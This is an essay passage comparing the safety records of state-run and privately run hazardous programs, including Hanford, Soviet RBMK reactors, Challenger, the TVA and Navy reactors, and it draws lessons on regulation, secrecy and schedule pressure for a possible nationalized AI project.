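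Hausman suggests that profit explains the result. A reactor in a competitive market makes a lot of money while it runs, so an accident that shuts it down is expensive. The old utilities could largely recover their costs from customers, so they had less to lose. She adds that this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

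The improvement may also be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found much smaller effects on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The safest reading is that profit-seeking owners didn't make these reactors noticeably more dangerous, contrary to what critics of the sales had feared.

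The owner of a finished reactor makes money by keeping it running smoothly, which usually means keeping it safe, while a frontier lab makes money by releasing a better model sooner. Hausman's result therefore applies much better to the kind of AI safety that customers buy, such as reliability, than to decisions about whether to delay a release.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of reactor licensing, finds that American reactors that had longer reviews before they were licensed to operate went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The finding holds under many statistical controls, but it is still a correlation. It suggests that a regulator's delay can improve safety, at least when the regulator knows what to look for.

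### Plutonium at Hanford

These studies compare ordinary operations, but a national AI project would be a large and urgent state program. The nearest precedent is probably the American nuclear weapons complex. The federal government owned the Hanford site in Washington State, where contractors such as DuPont and General Electric made plutonium from 1944 onward. Neither the government nor the contractors had to sell the plutonium to customers, but they still had production targets to meet, first because of the war and then because of the arms race with the Soviet Union.

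In 1945, operators at the state-owned Hanford site processed reactor fuel after short cooling times because the military wanted plutonium quickly, and large amounts of radioactive iodine drifted over the surrounding farmland. Half of this iodine decays about every eight days, so cooling fuel for 90 days instead of 16 removes more than 99% of the iodine left at day 16. Many proposals for AI also rely on waiting as a safety measure, and state ownership did not ensure that operators waited at Hanford.

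Secrecy kept outsiders from objecting. In December 1949, Hanford deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, probably to test equipment for detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. People living downwind first learned of this experiment, the Green Run, in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of documents.

The Atomic Energy Commission set the production targets for the nuclear weapons plants and also wrote and enforced their safety rules. It was responsible for civilian reactors as well until Congress broke it up in 1974. One new agency took over the development of nuclear power, and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the safety regulator (Rothwell, 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*). The weapons plants went to the development agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and they continued to regulate themselves.

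Private ownership didn't protect workers in the same program. *Forgotten Exposures* (Makhijani, Franke and Zerriffi, 2000) examines three privately owned factories that processed uranium for American weapons in the 1940s and 1950s. Working conditions were very poor, and many workers received radiation doses far above the standards of the time. Like Hanford, the factories supplied a government that urgently wanted weapons, and a private lab building AI for the military could be in a similar position.

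Congress created an outside watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. The board can inspect the plants and make recommendations, which the secretary of energy has to accept or reject in public, but it can't fine the department or close a plant. By 1988 Hanford had already produced most of the plutonium it would ever make. The government now spends roughly $3 billion a year on the site, mostly on cleanup to keep other people safe, but it began spending heavily only when it no longer urgently needed the plutonium.

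### Soviet reactors before Chernobyl

The Soviet civilian reactor program had targets to meet even though it had no private competitors and, unlike Hanford, no weapons deadline. The economic plan specified how much generating capacity the ministries had to build and how much electricity the plants had to supply.

The reactor design used at Chernobyl had two serious flaws. The nuclear reaction could speed up when water in the core turned to steam, and the control rods meant to stop the reaction had graphite sections that could briefly increase it as the rods went in. Engineers noticed the second problem in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants they would deal with it but didn't. The design had already shown signs of instability in a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, but operators elsewhere learned little about it.

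Targets also affected the night of the accident. Chernobyl's fourth reactor went into service at the end of 1983, before engineers had shown that its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. They were trying again on April 25, 1986, when the regional grid controller asked them to keep supplying electricity. The delay of about nine hours left the test to a night shift that was less prepared for it. The reactor exploded early the next morning.

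Few people were in a position to object to the design. The Soviet nuclear regulator was less than three years old and had little power over the ministries. Anatoly Aleksandrov, the scientific head of the reactor program, was also president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His prestige and that of Soviet science depended on the design's success.

An international advisory group first relied on the Soviet account and mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, with more information, it shifted much of the responsibility to the reactor's design and to how the Soviet system managed safety. After the accident, engineers made the remaining reactors of this type much more stable by changing their control rods and fuel. The Soviet state owned every reactor in the country, so it could have ordered these changes in 1983 without losing customers to a competitor.

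The comparison with AI is limited because Soviet specialists already understood the flaw, while the developers of an advanced AI model may not know what is wrong with it. The Soviet failure was in not sharing or acting on what the specialists knew. But a state lab could easily repeat this mistake if its designers also judged the safety of their own designs.

### NASA before the Challenger accident

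On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers disputed the recommendation, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

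NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, so it faced some market pressure even as a government agency. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that the schedule had strained the program, and criticized NASA for placing safety staff under the managers whose work they were supposed to check. Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, didn't want to displease NASA, its most important customer.

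The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had grown used to the problem, and disputed the idea that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights without causing an accident, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Schedule pressure still matters in her account, but it works slowly, by changing what people regard as normal. AI developers could fall into the same habit if their models often misbehaved in small ways and nothing terrible followed.

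People's estimates of the danger also depended on their jobs. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. This supports Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that the people who estimate the risk from a national AI project shouldn't also manage it.

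After the Challenger accident, NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months, far longer than any AI lab has paused its work. The government also moved most commercial satellites to other rockets, which removed one source of schedule pressure. These were large sacrifices, though NASA was protecting its own astronauts and reputation as much as anyone else's safety. The lessons also faded. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven people, and investigators again found schedule pressure and safety staff without enough independence.

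### Which activities states own

Disasters like these don't show that governments are more careless owners than private companies, because a list of private disasters would look just as bad. Private companies ran the Fukushima reactors and the Bhopal chemical plant. A fair comparison also has to allow for what governments choose to own. They build nuclear weapons and launch astronauts, which is dangerous under any management, and they often keep hospitals and mines open after private owners would have closed them.

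Selection can also make state ownership look better than it is. China's government kept the largest mines, and a state-owned company must meet certain standards before it can sell shares to the public. Konisky and Teodoro remove some of this bias by comparing facilities within the same industries. Jia and Nie handle it better by following mines that stayed state-owned throughout, and their results are a reason to examine supervision first, then ownership.

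### When public owners have been careful

The Tennessee Valley Authority shows what a strong regulator can do. The federal government owned its nuclear power plants, as it did Hanford, but unlike Hanford they had an outside regulator that could keep them closed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1985, when its plants had serious safety problems, the authority shut down all five of its operating reactors, and it needed the commission's approval to restart them. The first came back in 1988 and the last in 2007.

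The authority could also pay for the repairs, since it sells electricity to millions of people. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public managers who have to ask politicians for money find it harder to comply. A state AI lab that needed impressive results to get its next budget would have a reason to hurry even without rivals.

Public information helps a regulator and can partly replace a weak one. In China, more newspapers were associated with fewer mine deaths, while people living near Hanford couldn't demand protection from releases they didn't know about. A national AI project would be hard to open to the public in this way, because the details that reveal a danger might also help a foreign rival or a thief. Inspectors with security clearances could see more than the public, but they couldn't create the same public pressure.

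The table gives a rough judgment of each case. "Outside regulator" means one with the power to stop the work.

| Case | Outside regulator | Public information | Secure funding | Urgent rivalry | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford until 1988 | No | Very little | Yes | Yes | Poor |
| Soviet reactors before 1986 | Barely | Very little | Partly | No | Poor |
| Shuttle before Challenger | No | Partly | No | Partly | Poor |
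| TVA reactors after 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Better |
| US Navy reactors | No | Very little | Yes | Yes | Very good |

The US Navy's reactors are an exception. The United States developed them in secret during the Cold War, under an office that largely regulates itself, yet the Navy says they have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That office controls the reactors from design to disposal, and its director serves an eight-year term, so anyone who neglects safety is likely to still be there when it causes problems. The Navy also has a strong interest in safety because its sailors live beside the reactors and a single accident could lead foreign ports to refuse its ships.

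A well-run state AI project could perhaps copy some of this, including the long terms and the undivided responsibility. The experience would be harder to copy, because the Navy has operated similar reactors for decades and learned from small faults, while each new generation of AI models can do things the last one couldn't. If the most serious failure came early, the project would have little chance to learn.

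Outside checks have also tended to arrive late. Hanford got its safety board 44 years after it began making plutonium, and the TVA's long shutdown began ten years after a serious fire at its Browns Ferry plant. A government that nationalized its AI labs because it feared a foreign rival would be in a hurry from the start, so before the project began, lawmakers would have to give a regulator the power to stop it.
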